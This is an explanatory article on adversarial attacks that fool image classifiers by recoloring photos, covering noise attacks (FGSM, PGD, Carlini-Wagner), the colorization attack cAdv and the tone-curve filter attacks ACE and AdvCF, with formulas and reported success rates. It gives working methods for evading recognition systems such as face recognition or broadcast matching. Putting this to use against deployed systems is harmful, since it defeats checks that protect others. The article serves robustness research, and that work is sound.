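# Colorization and Photo-Filter Attacks on Image Classifiers

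## What is a color attack, and why recolor an image instead of adding noise?

A color attack makes an image classifier fail by changing the colors of a photograph. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "bicycle". An adversarial image is a picture altered so that the classifier mislabels it but people would still give it the original label. Most research on adversarial images has dealt with noise spread over the whole picture and too faint for people to notice. A color attack makes larger changes, often ones that anyone could see with the two versions side by side. For example, a beige wall may turn green, or a street may take on the warm cast of a phone filter. The mathematics of color attacks comes mostly from the older noise attacks.

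### How noise fools a classifier

A digital color image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three of them, for the amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the classifier Inception v3, holds 268,203 such values. From them the network computes one score per class, the logit, and a last step called softmax turns the logits $Z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

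$$F_i = \frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}$$

Suppose a network with only three classes is given a photograph of a panda and computes logits of 3 for panda, 1 for gibbon and 0 for bicycle. Softmax converts these to probabilities of roughly 84, 11 and 4 percent, and the label is the class with the highest probability. To change the label, an attacker has to make another class's logit higher than the panda logit.

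Gradients show which way to push. In training, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights (the internal numbers that determine the scores) in small steps that lower a loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixel values. That gives, for every value in the image, the direction in which a small change makes the output worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a single step in that direction:

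$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $J$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value moves up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$. In their best-known example, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, a step of $\varepsilon = 0.007$ changes the prediction from "panda" to "gibbon". That step is about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record.

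Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change is enough to fool a classifier. If a score adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$, then shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the unfavorable direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With 268,203 inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the score shifts by nearly 1,900 times $m$, though no single input has changed visibly. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

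The number $\varepsilon$ in this attack is an L-infinity bound, a limit on the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i - x'_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Under the L-infinity bound, the attacker can change every value in the picture by up to $\varepsilon$. L-infinity is one of the $L_p$ norms, a family of distances that add up or compare pixel differences in various ways.

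Many small steps usually find a better adversarial image than one large step. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $S$ the set of changes that the rules allow. The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step has left the set. Under an L-infinity bound, it simply clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that an attacker with gradients would rarely do much better. The same pattern of stepping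 and clipping also works when the numbers under adjustment are the settings of a photo filter.

A second tool that color attacks took over is the loss of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They compared seven objectives for an attacker to minimize, and cross-entropy, the usual training loss, did worst. Their preferred objective works on the logits directly. For an attacker who will accept any wrong label, it reads

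$$f(x') = \max\big(Z(x')_l - \max_{i \ne l} Z(x')_i,\; -\kappa\big)$$

with $l$ the original label. In the panda example, $f$ is 3 minus 1, or 2. It reaches 0 when the gibbon's logit draws level and goes negative once the gibbon leads. The constant $\kappa$ sets how large a lead is worth pursuing: at $\kappa = 0$ a bare win suffices, and a larger value yields a more confident mistake. The noise attack minimizes $\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,f(x')$, where the first term is the squared distance from the original and $c$ sets the balance between the two aims. A color attack can keep $f$ and drop the pixel distance.

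### Access, success and defense

The attack on the panda was untargeted, since any wrong label would do. A targeted attack is harder because it succeeds only if the classifier returns a label the attacker chose beforehand. The success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier mislabels or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class. Readers should check whether that share includes images the classifier already got wrong, since a classifier with 80 percent accuracy mislabels a fifth of its images before any attack.

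All the formulas above need the gradients of the classifier under attack, which are available only to an attacker with white-box access. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the classifier's outputs, but can still make the image against a substitute network and try it on the real target. If the image also fools the target, the attack is said to transfer. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*, add a gray-box class between white-box and black-box and concede that no clear line divides the three.

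The main defense is adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images generated anew as it learns. Mądry and colleagues express it as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed images, with the loss averaged over images and labels. Training this way on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2 or 90.4 percent, depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit came from choosing the worst case. On CIFAR-10, a harder, standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network of Mądry and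 colleagues kept only 46 percent accuracy against the strongest attack they tried.

### Who compares the image with its original?

An L-infinity bound is used as a proxy for invisibility, which matters only if someone might compare the altered image with the original. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would need to make their changes invisible, and found no compelling case.

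Their examples show how much freedom attackers have. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognizes the broadcast, but can crop the picture or re-film a screen because the viewers want the stream and tolerate the changes. A banned visitor trying to get past face recognition at a guarded entrance can wear any disguise that the guards take for a real, uncovered face. The favorite example in the noise literature, a subtly altered stop sign that confuses self-driving cars, is the weakest case for subtle changes, because a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

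They also object to using $L_p$ norms to measure how noticeable a change is. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, yet for most images it is a large change in every $L_p$ norm. Similarly, turning a red patch with RGB values (200, 30, 30) into a blue one with (30, 30, 200) changes two of the three values by 170 steps out of 255, about 95 times the $\varepsilon$ of the panda example, yet the new color would look ordinary on a parked car.

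Color attacks rely on the distinction between indistinguishable and non-suspicious images. An image is *indistinguishable* if a viewer cannot tell it from its original, and *non-suspicious* if a viewer who sees it without the original does not suspect manipulation. *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020), which introduced the filter attack AdvCF, argues that in practice people see adversarial images without the originals, so the relevant requirement is the weaker one, that the image be non-suspicious.

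Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable attack can have advantages, such as deniability or going undetected for longer. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow, who also devised the one-step noise attack, adds in a note that work on small perturbations remains useful as basic research. Small perturbations are also convenient because the altered image can safely keep the original's label without anyone checking it. An attack that doesn't limit the size of the change loses this convenience.

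The argument also counts against the need for natural-looking colors. If the pirate's audience tolerates a re-filmed screen, it will also tolerate purple skin, so natural-looking colors gain the pirate nothing. They matter when a person will look at the picture and would object to odd colors. For privacy, someone who shares a holiday photograph may want to keep software from inferring where it was taken, but still want the picture to look nice to friends, who never see the original. *Adversarial Color Enhancement* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020), the paper behind the earlier filter attack ACE, includes experiments on images from a research challenge about this problem.

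### What an unrestricted adversarial image has to satisfy

An unrestricted attack has no limit on how much it can change an image's pixels. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest for such attacks. Defenders would submit classifiers that tell birds from bicycles and may abstain when unsure, and attackers would submit any image they liked. An attacker would win if all the human judges agreed on which of the two the image showed and the classifier confidently gave the other answer.

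Later work usually asks for more. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on human viewers, collected four conditions that the literature states informally:

- The attacker has modified an image, and no $L_p$ bound on pixel values describes the modification.
- A person would give the original and the modified image the same label.
- The classifier labeled the original correctly and mislabels the modified image.
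- A person who sees the modified image on its own does not perceive it as modified.

Under the third condition, images that the classifier got wrong before the attack don't count toward the success rate. The fourth condition goes beyond the contest rules, which required only agreement on the label and an error by the model. A lurid green bicycle under an orange sky could win the contest but fail this condition because it looks suspicious. No formula can determine whether an image meets the condition, so researchers have to show the images to people.

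### Why color, and the two main routes

Color suits the purpose because people name objects by shape more than by color, so a dog in the wrong color is still recognizably a dog. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) starts from this "shape bias". Recoloring also shifts whole groups of similar pixels together, so it leaves none of the grain that denoising defenses try to remove. But as Fazlija and colleagues note, a wall looks natural in many colors, while a face or the sky looks natural in very few.

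Hosseini and Poovendran's attack shifts the hue (position on the color wheel) of all pixels by one random amount and their saturation (colorfulness) by another, while keeping their brightness value fixed. It tries new random shifts until the classifier misclassifies the image. With up to 1,000 tries per image on CIFAR-10, the attack cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, from 93.6 to 5.7 percent, and the accuracy of a network Mądry and colleagues had trained against noise from 87.3 to 8.4 percent.

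Random trial is slow, and a single shift for the whole picture recolors skin and sky along with everything else. Later attackers therefore computed gradients, and some of them also changed how they described color. In RGB, all three numbers carry both brightness and color. Equal numerical steps in RGB also don't look equally large, a flaw that Laidlaw and Feizi noticed, according to the survey of earlier attacks in *Natural Color Fool* (2022). The CIELAB color space separates brightness from color. Its L channel gives lightness, from black to white, while the a channel runs from green to red and the b channel from blue to yellow. Equal steps in CIELAB look approximately equal in size, as its designers intended. The L channel alone is a gray-scale version of the photograph, so an attacker can preserve the outlines and shading by holding L fixed and changing only a and b.

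Colorization networks use this split. They learn from many photographs to predict the a and b channels from L, so they can color black-and-white pictures. The attack cAdv, by Bhattad and colleagues, steers a pretrained colorization network toward colors that make the classifier mislabel the image. ACE and AdvCF instead use gradient descent to adjust a photo filter, a set of tone curves like those in Photoshop that map every red, green or blue value to a new one. Zhao and colleagues prefer the filter because it has few parameters and anyone can read its curves, whereas a colorization network has a huge number of parameters and it is hard to see how it arrives at its colors. However, the network has learned which colors usually go with which objects, while a basic tone curve treats two pixels with the same values alike, even if one belongs to a face and the other to the wall behind it.

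## How does cAdv steer a colorization network?

cAdv strips the color from a photograph, has a neural network paint it back in, and adjusts the network's instructions until the repainted picture fools the classifier. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2020) introduced the attack in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. Their hope was that a network trained on natural photographs would keep its colors plausible even while an attacker steered it toward a wrong label. They did not have to build such a network. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors*, had already made one for people who want to color black-and-white pictures, and had released the trained model.

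### The colorization network

A gray-scale photograph leaves many colors open. A T-shirt that comes out mid-gray may have been blue, red or green, and nothing in the picture settles which. The network of Zhang and colleagues lets a user click on the shirt and pick a color, and then colors the whole picture to match. For a picture of $H$ by $W$ pixels, it takes three inputs:

- The lightness channel $X_L$ has one number per pixel. It is the L channel of the CIELAB color space.
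- The color hints $X_{ab}$ have two numbers per pixel. They hold the a and b values of the chosen color at the few points where the user gave one, and zeros everywhere else.
- The mask $M$ has one number per pixel, a 1 where there is a hint and a 0 where there is none.

The network needs the mask because zero for both a and b is itself a color, neutral gray. Without the mask, a request for gray would look the same as no request. The network outputs an a and a b value for every pixel, which combine with the original L channel to make a full-color picture.

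Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that researchers also use to train most of the classifiers in this field. To imitate a user's hints, they gave the network the true average color of small patches in each picture, about eight on average. The patches were at most 9 by 9 pixels and mostly near the middle of the picture. For 1 percent of the pictures, they revealed every color so that the network would learn to copy the colors it was given.

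A hint colors much more than its own patch. In a toy picture of a gray square on a black one, a single colored point at the center filled the gray square. In photographs, the network also uses what it has learned about objects, so a hint on one part of an object usually colors the rest of it. Where there is no hint nearby, the network uses the colors such objects had in its training data. A hint overrides those colors even when it is absurd. For example, three green points on an actor's face turned his face green. An attacker who controls the hints can therefore make the network produce unusual colors.

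A side branch of the network predicts how likely each color is at each pixel. Zhang and colleagues divided the a-b plane into cells of 10 by 10 units and kept the 313 that contain displayable colors. The branch gives every pixel a probability for each of these cells. The original program used these probabilities to suggest a palette, with shades of green for vegetation and a much wider choice for a parrot. cAdv uses them to find the parts of a photograph that could plausibly have been another color.

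### Two ways to attack through the network

The attacker feeds the output of a colorization network $C$, with weights $\theta$, into the classifier $F$ and wants $F$ to return a chosen class $t$. Bhattad and colleagues use cross-entropy as the loss $J$, which for a targeted attack is minus the logarithm of the probability of class $t$. In the panda example, "bicycle" has a probability of about 4 percent, which gives a loss of about 3.2. At 99 percent, the loss would be 0.01.

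One way to lower the loss is to retrain the colorization network:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta J\big(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M; \theta)),\, t\big)$$

Bhattad and colleagues found this version the easiest to optimize, but its colors are unrealistic and often typical of the target class. This happens because everything the network has learned about natural colors is in its weights, and the loss contains no term for realism, so each update can overwrite that knowledge. Hints don't help much either, since nothing ensures that the network still follows them once its weights change.

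The other way is to leave the weights alone and change what goes into the network:

$$X_{ab}^*,\, M^* = \arg\min_{X_{ab},\, M} J\big(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M; \theta)),\, t\big)$$

The version of cAdv used for the paper's results changes both the hints and the mask. In each round, the colorization network colors the picture using the current hints and mask, and the classifier scores it. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss back through both networks, from the classifier's score to the pixel colors and then to the hints and mask. An optimizer then adjusts both inputs slightly to lower the loss. Changing only the hints or only the mask also works, but it takes longer and gives slightly worse results.

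The mask starts out as zeros and ones, but gradient steps need numbers that can change gradually, so during the attack its entries act more like weights on the hints. At 224 by 224 pixels, the hints and mask together hold 150,528 numbers, the same as the RGB picture, so cAdv has as many numbers to adjust as a noise attack. But they all have to pass through a network that turns hints into broad areas of color, which keeps cAdv from producing noise.

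### Which colors to protect

Even with its weights fixed, the network can color a road purple if the hints steer it toward purple. Noise attacks can treat all pixels alike because their changes are tiny, but a large color change in the wrong place is jarring. Bhattad and colleagues therefore divide the image into parts that people expect to be a certain color and parts that could be any color. Their examples are roads, which are generally gray, and umbrellas, which come in many colors.

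They measure this with entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. If $p_q$ is the probability of color $q$ at a pixel, the pixel's entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{q=1}^{313} p_q \log p_q$$

Suppose the network gives a pixel on the road a 90 percent probability of being one gray and a 10 percent probability of being a neighboring gray. The pixel's entropy, using natural logarithms, is about 0.33. If the network gives a pixel on the umbrella a 10 percent probability of being each of ten colors, that pixel's entropy is about 2.3. The maximum, when all 313 colors are equally likely, is about 5.7.

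A network trained on ImageNet can easily color roads. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), an earlier paper from the same group, found that dull colors outnumber saturated ones in ImageNet by orders of magnitude, because so many of the pictures contain clouds, pavement, dirt and walls.

A photograph of a woman crossing a gray road under a red umbrella illustrates the whole procedure. The entropy values in this example are invented.

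1. The attacker blurs the a and b channels of the original photograph with a Gaussian filter, a weighted average over neighboring pixels, with a width of $\sigma = 3$. This removes small specks of color, such as a reflection on the wet umbrella.
2. A standard clustering method sorts the pixels into 8 segments by their a and b values. Here they might be the road, the overcast sky, a hedge, the woman's skin, a brick wall, her yellow raincoat, a blue car and the umbrella.
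3. The attacker averages the entropy over each segment. Say the road comes out at 0.9, the sky at 1.2, the hedge at 1.5, the skin at 1.6 and the wall at 2.1, with the raincoat, the car and the umbrella all near 3.
4. The attacker picks the $k$ segments with the lowest averages. With $k = 4$, these are the road, the sky, the hedge and the skin.
5. From points in those segments, the attacker takes 50 hints with their true colors and enters them in $X_{ab}$ and $M$. The optimization starts from there.

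The road, sky, hedge and face now start with hints in their real colors, which the colorization network spreads through the surrounding areas. The umbrella, raincoat and car have no hints, so the attack can turn them teal or orange with little loss of realism.

The protection is weaker than it sounds for two reasons. First, the clustering uses only color, not position, so a gray umbrella would probably end up in the same segment as the gray road. Some of the hints would then fall on the umbrella and keep it gray, even though it could plausibly be another color. Second, the true-color hints are only a starting point, and the optimizer can change them along with everything else, with no set limit. A gray road usually stays gray because the attack starts from that color and can make easier changes elsewhere.

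### How many hints, and where

Using more hints, or taking them from more segments, makes the colors more realistic but less varied. With very few hints, most of the picture depends on the network's default colors and the optimizer's changes to them. The hedge and the face have no hints to keep them near their original colors, and the network follows odd instructions as readily as sensible ones, so strange colors can appear. More hints bring the result closer to the original photograph. Raising $k$ has a similar effect because it adds hints to segments that would otherwise be free to change, and at $k = 8$ every segment has some.

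With 500 hints, the largest number used, the colors often become unrealistic again. Bhattad and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between matching the true colors at 500 places and including colors that fool the classifier. They say this leaves the optimizer so little room that it produces unnatural solutions.

Zhang and colleagues' tests of the colorization network support this account. When they revealed true colors at random points, accuracy kept improving into the hundreds of points, so having many hints does no harm in itself. But when they placed two conflicting hints, a blue point and a red one, inside an evenly gray square, the network drew an uneven seam between the two colors. Green and pink points produced a sharper seam. An attack that tries to shift the color of a wall already dotted with true-color hints creates the same conflict in many places at once, so it should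 produce patches and seams.

Bhattad and colleagues chose $k = 4$ and 50 hints, roughly one hint per thousand pixels, as the best compromise between variety, realism and attack strength. They chose these values by testing on ImageNet pictures, and other kinds of photographs might need different values.

### Settings and success

Bhattad and colleagues optimized with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number separately, using a learning rate of 0.0001. The attack stops when the classifier returns the target class and its confidence changes by no more than 0.05 from one iteration to the next. The second condition keeps the attack from ending on an image that the classifier has only just begun to assign to the target class.

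The tests used images from ten ImageNet classes, and the classifier had labeled every image correctly before the attack. With white-box access, cAdv reached targeted success rates of 99.7 to 100 percent on three standard networks, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG19. Ten classes are a small part of ImageNet's thousand, but these rates are strong evidence that the colorization network can produce the colors an attacker needs. Transferring to other networks and withstanding defenses are harder tests.

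In their ACE paper, Zhao and colleagues ran cAdv on Inception v3 and got a lower success rate, 91.8 percent, even though they counted any wrong label as a success. The network probably explains part of the difference, since their ACE attack also did worst on Inception v3 among the five classifiers they tried. They also set $k = 8$ to get the most realistic colors, which puts true-color hints in every segment and leaves the attack less freedom.

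The idea also works with another colorization network and on newer classifiers. Sahay's *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* combines it with a different colorizer and reports success rates of 90 to 93 percent on transformers, which are newer than convolutional classifiers.

Bhattad and colleagues also used cAdv to attack a network that captions photographs, aiming to change one word of the caption and keep the rest. They report that this attack succeeded too, without visible artifacts.

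### Smooth changes and color stains

The difference between a cAdv image and the original consists of broad, smooth areas of color that mostly end where objects end, whereas the difference made by a noise attack looks like fine grain. The colorization network produces these smooth areas because it learned to reproduce the pattern in natural photographs, where color varies little within an object and changes at its edge. The edges are visible in the lightness channel, which cAdv leaves unchanged. When the optimizer changes a hint on the umbrella, the network spreads the new color across the fabric and tends to stop at the rim.

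The network doesn't always spread a color over the right area. In the user tests of Zhang and colleagues, one person's colors for a pair of jeans spilled into the background, and a green meant to cover the top of another picture never reached its left side. These users were trying to make realistic pictures. An attack searches for whatever lowers the classifier's loss, so it won't necessarily avoid such failures and may well exploit them.

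Zhao and colleagues object that cAdv causes "abnormal color stains", and their ACE paper shows examples. Their measurements are consistent with this. The largest change to any single value was 116 steps out of 255 for cAdv, against 46 for ACE. The overall change, measured by the $L_2$ norm, was about half as large for cAdv (20.5 against 40.6), though its smaller images account for some of that gap. Both attacks altered a little over 40 percent of the pixels. These figures suggest that cAdv's changes are very strong in a few places and much weaker elsewhere, while ACE's vary less in strength.

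The fixed lightness channel may help explain why these places look like stains. Zhang and colleagues point out that in natural images, color almost never changes without a change in lightness. At the border between a red car and a green hedge, for instance, the lightness nearly always changes too. cAdv cannot change the lightness, so wherever it introduces a color border in the middle of an even surface, it creates an isoluminant blob, a patch that differs from its surroundings only in color. A pink patch on a plain wall, with no shadow or edge to account for it, looks like spilled dye.

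It is less certain how much the stains matter. Zhao and colleagues chose the examples themselves while presenting a rival attack. In the user study for their later AdvCF paper, people preferred cAdv's images to AdvCF's more often than not.

### What the colorization network imposes on the attack

The colorization network that cAdv uses has a fixed output size, so according to Zhao and colleagues the attack can only produce images of 224 by 224 pixels. That is large enough for many classifiers but too small for Inception v3, which takes 299 by 299. It is also of little use to someone who wants to post a full-size photograph. One could enlarge the a and b channels and combine them with the full-size lightness channel, but the classifier would then receive a somewhat different image from the one the attack had optimized.

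The colorization network also loses some fidelity before any attack begins. Even when Zhang and colleagues gave it the true color of every point, its output did not match the original perfectly. In another test, novices spent one minute per picture adding hints without seeing the original colors. Viewers then saw each result and the real photograph for one second apiece and tried to pick the fake. They chose wrongly 30 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the colorizations were perfect. cAdv has an advantage over those novices because it takes its hints from the real photograph, but it uses a network whose colorizations people could often detect even without an attack.

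The colorization network learns which colors are usual entirely from its training pictures. The entropy values also depend on those pictures, so a segment counts as ambiguous if similar things had many colors in ImageNet, whether or not that holds for the picture under attack. The published tests favored the attack because the colorization network and the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, and the test images came from it too. On medical scans or satellite images, the colors would probably be worse and the choice of which segments to protect less reliable. An attacker could train a new colorization network for such images, but that requires a large collection of them, whereas a tone curve needs no training.

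The most awkward property of cAdv for a defender is its lack of an explicit bound. Against a noise attack, a defender can raise $\varepsilon$ step by step, measure the drop in accuracy, and train against the worst image within a given limit. The AdvCF paper points out that cAdv has no comparable limit. Its only controls are the number and locations of the hints, which influence the colors only indirectly. With 50 hints, one photograph may stay close to its original colors while another changes greatly. A defender can still test a classifier on cAdv images, but cannot state how much recoloring the classifier withstands.

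## How does a photo filter become an attack?

ACE and AdvCF use a tone curve instead of cAdv's colorization network. Photographers adjust tone curves to brighten shadows or warm up a dull picture. The attacks use gradient descent to adjust the curve until the classifier gives a wrong label.

### From a photographer's curve to a differentiable one

A tone curve is a graph that maps each pixel's value before an edit, on a horizontal axis from 0 to 1, to its value afterward, on the vertical axis. A straight diagonal line leaves the picture unchanged. Pulling the middle of the line upward brightens the mid-tones, and bending it into an S, lower in the shadows and higher in the highlights, increases the contrast. Programs such as Photoshop and Lightroom also let users draw separate curves for red, green and blue. Raising the red curve and lowering the blue one makes the picture's colors warmer.

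To use gradients, an attacker needs a curve with numerical settings and a way to calculate how much each setting affects each pixel. Zhao and colleagues found such a curve in *Exposure* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2017), an automatic retouching system that uses neural networks to improve a raw photograph in five steps. At each step, the system selects a standard edit, such as exposure, white balance or color curves, and sets its strength. Training the networks required gradients, so every edit had to be differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in a setting changes the output. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the smooth curve of an editing program with a chain of straight pieces. They found that eight pieces were enough for typical edits, because professionals mostly make subtle adjustments that keep the curve close to the diagonal.

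They also wanted edits that work at any resolution. Their system chooses its settings on a 64 by 64 pixel copy and then applies them to the full photograph, which may measure 6,000 by 4,000. An attacker can likewise find a curve using the small picture that a classifier takes as input, then apply it to the full-size photograph, whereas cAdv is limited to 224 by 224 pixels. A careful attacker would test the finished file, because the classifier will shrink it again, and applying the curve before shrinking gives slightly different pixels from applying it afterward.

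### The formula

Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal pieces and give each piece a positive parameter $\theta$. For a value $x$ that falls into piece $k$, the filter in AdvCF returns

$$F_\theta(x) = \frac{\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_{k-1} + \big(Kx - (k-1)\big)\,\theta_k}{\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_K}$$

The numerator sums the parameters of all the pieces below $x$, plus a fraction of $\theta_k$ that depends on how far $x$ lies into its own piece. Dividing by the total scales the result to between 0 and 1, so each parameter sets its piece's share of the output range. Doubling all the parameters changes nothing, since only their ratios matter.

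If every parameter equals the same number $c$, the formula becomes

$$F_\theta(x) = \frac{(k-1)c + (Kx - k + 1)c}{Kc} = x$$

and the photograph stays as it was. Within piece $k$ the slope of the curve is $K\theta_k$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. This is always positive, so the curve always rises. If one pixel has more red than another before the edit, it still has more red afterward, and the picture can never turn into a photographic negative.

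The curve maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, because the numerator is 0 at $x = 0$ and equals the denominator at $x = 1$. Black, white, and any other color whose RGB values are all 0 or 1, such as pure red (1, 0, 0), therefore stay the same. This means an attacker using a tone curve cannot tint an overexposed sky or the pure white background of a product photograph.

Suppose $K = 4$ and the parameters are (0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.25), which add up to 1.75. The value 0.6 lies in the third piece, 0.4 of the way along it, so the filter returns (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.4 × 1) / 1.75, or 0.514. The filter changes other values as follows.

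| Value before | Value after |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 |
| 0.6 | 0.514 |
| 0.75 | 0.857 |
| 1 | 1 |

In the third piece the slope is about 2.3, so contrast more than doubles there. Two spots with values of 0.5 and 0.6 differ by 0.1 before the edit and by 0.23 after it. In the other pieces the slope is about 0.57, so contrast shrinks. The large third parameter also darkens the value at the bottom edge of its piece from 0.5 to 0.286. Raising any one parameter pushes the values above its piece up and the values below it down, because that piece then takes up more of the fixed output range.

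### One curve or three?

The formula describes a single channel, and its effect on color depends greatly on whether red, green and blue share one curve. A shared curve keeps equal values equal, so it cannot tint a gray road. The curve in the example turns a mid-gray pixel (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into a darker gray (0.286, 0.286, 0.286). Because a shared curve always rises, it also keeps the three values in order, so a red umbrella cannot turn blue. It can still shift some colors. An orange pixel (0.75, 0.5, 0.25) becomes (0.857, 0.286, 0.143), which is much closer to red.

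Using a separate curve for each color channel gives the attacker far more freedom. Applying the example curve to only the red channel turns mid-gray into (0.286, 0.5, 0.5), a dull teal.

The ACE paper is ambiguous about whether the three color channels share one curve. It says that the channels "are operated on in parallel" and that the parameters number "K in total", which suggests a shared curve. Later the same year, *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) said that the filter processes the three channels independently. This was the first version of the AdvCF paper, which still called the new attack ACE, and the later version keeps the statement. Even "independently" could mean that one curve is applied to each channel in turn, and the algorithm in both versions lists only $K$ parameters. But Hu and colleagues,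 who introduced the filter, give red, green and blue their own curves, and the AdvCF paper uses the plural "color curves" when it describes a single attacked picture.

The attack therefore more likely uses a separate curve for each channel. With 64 pieces per channel, it would then adjust 192 numbers, while a noise attack on a 299 by 299 pixel picture adjusts 268,203.

### ACE puts a price on bending the curve

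ACE requires its parameters to lie between 0 and 1 and to add up to 1, so the denominator of the formula drops out. An unchanged photograph corresponds to a value of $1/K$ for every parameter. The attack then looks for the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \; f\big(F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_i \Big(\theta_i - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the Carlini and Wagner loss, which is the original label's logit minus the highest logit among the other labels. The second term is a penalty that grows as the curve moves away from the diagonal, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

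The four-piece example shows how the two terms trade off. Its parameters, rescaled to sum to 1, are (0.143, 0.143, 0.571, 0.143). Their squared distances from 0.25 sum to 0.138, so the penalty at $\lambda = 5$ is 0.69. In the earlier panda example, "panda" led "gibbon" by 2 logits. Bending the curve into this shape lowers the total loss only if it cuts that lead by more than 0.69.

To improve the curve, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel value, as in a noise attack, and then combines these gradients to find how each of the curve's parameters affects the loss. A 299-by-299-pixel image has 89,401 values per channel, and their gradients are reduced to one number per piece of the curve. If brightening one patch of mid-tones would help the attack and brightening another would hurt it, the two effects largely cancel. This is why a curve has to make much larger changes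 than noise does to produce the same error.

Zhao and colleagues optimized ACE with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01 for up to 500 iterations, and stopped early when the attack no longer made progress. With 64 pieces and $\lambda = 5$, it reached white-box success rates between 93.2 and 99.9 percent on five ImageNet classifiers. It took about two seconds per picture in batches of 25. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 weakened the attack too much, and removing the penalty produced unrealistic colors.

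The penalty for a given edit also depends on the number of pieces $K$, which the ACE paper does not mention. If the attacker draws the same example curve with 64 pieces instead of 4, each old parameter splits into sixteen equal parts. The sum of squares becomes sixteen times smaller, and the penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.04. A fixed $\lambda$ therefore constrains the edit much less at a high $K$. Zhao and colleagues saw success rise slightly as they added pieces and attributed this to the wider choice of curves, but the weaker penalty may account for part of it.

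### AdvCF replaces the price with a limit

Under a penalty, the optimizer balances attack success against the size of the penalty separately for each picture. If a picture is hard to attack, it bends the curve further, at a higher penalty. Setting $\lambda = 5$ therefore doesn't define which recolorings the attacker may use, so a defender cannot test whether a classifier withstands all of them. In AdvCF, Zhao and colleagues dropped the penalty and required every parameter to stay between $1/K$ and $\varepsilon/K$. They wanted an explicit limit, which cAdv lacks, so that they could analyze robustness systematically.

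A photograph's filter space is the set of all images that the filter can make from it within these limits. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the space contains only the original. Increasing $\varepsilon$ keeps all the edits already allowed and adds stronger ones.

The attack searches this space by projected gradient descent, the same pattern of stepping and clipping as in noise attacks:

1. Set every parameter to $1/K$. The filtered picture is now identical to the original.
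2. Run the filtered picture through the classifier and compute $g$, the gradient of the Carlini-Wagner loss with respect to the parameters.
3. Take a step of length $\alpha$ against the gradient: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, g / \|g\|_2$.
4. Raise any parameter below $1/K$ to $1/K$, and lower any parameter above $\varepsilon/K$ to $\varepsilon/K$.
5. Apply the filter with the new parameters to the original photograph, and go back to step 2 until the allotted iterations run out. The output is a filtered picture that the classifier mislabels.

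Step 3 keeps the proportions of the gradient, unlike the sign step of a noise attack, so the pieces with the most influence on the classifier move furthest. In step 5, the attack always goes back to the original photograph, so even after a hundred iterations the result is a single edit that someone could copy into an editing program.

The parameters start at their lower limit, so at first they can only increase. This doesn't restrict the attack, because only the ratios between parameters affect the filter. The attack can flatten one piece by raising the parameters of the others.

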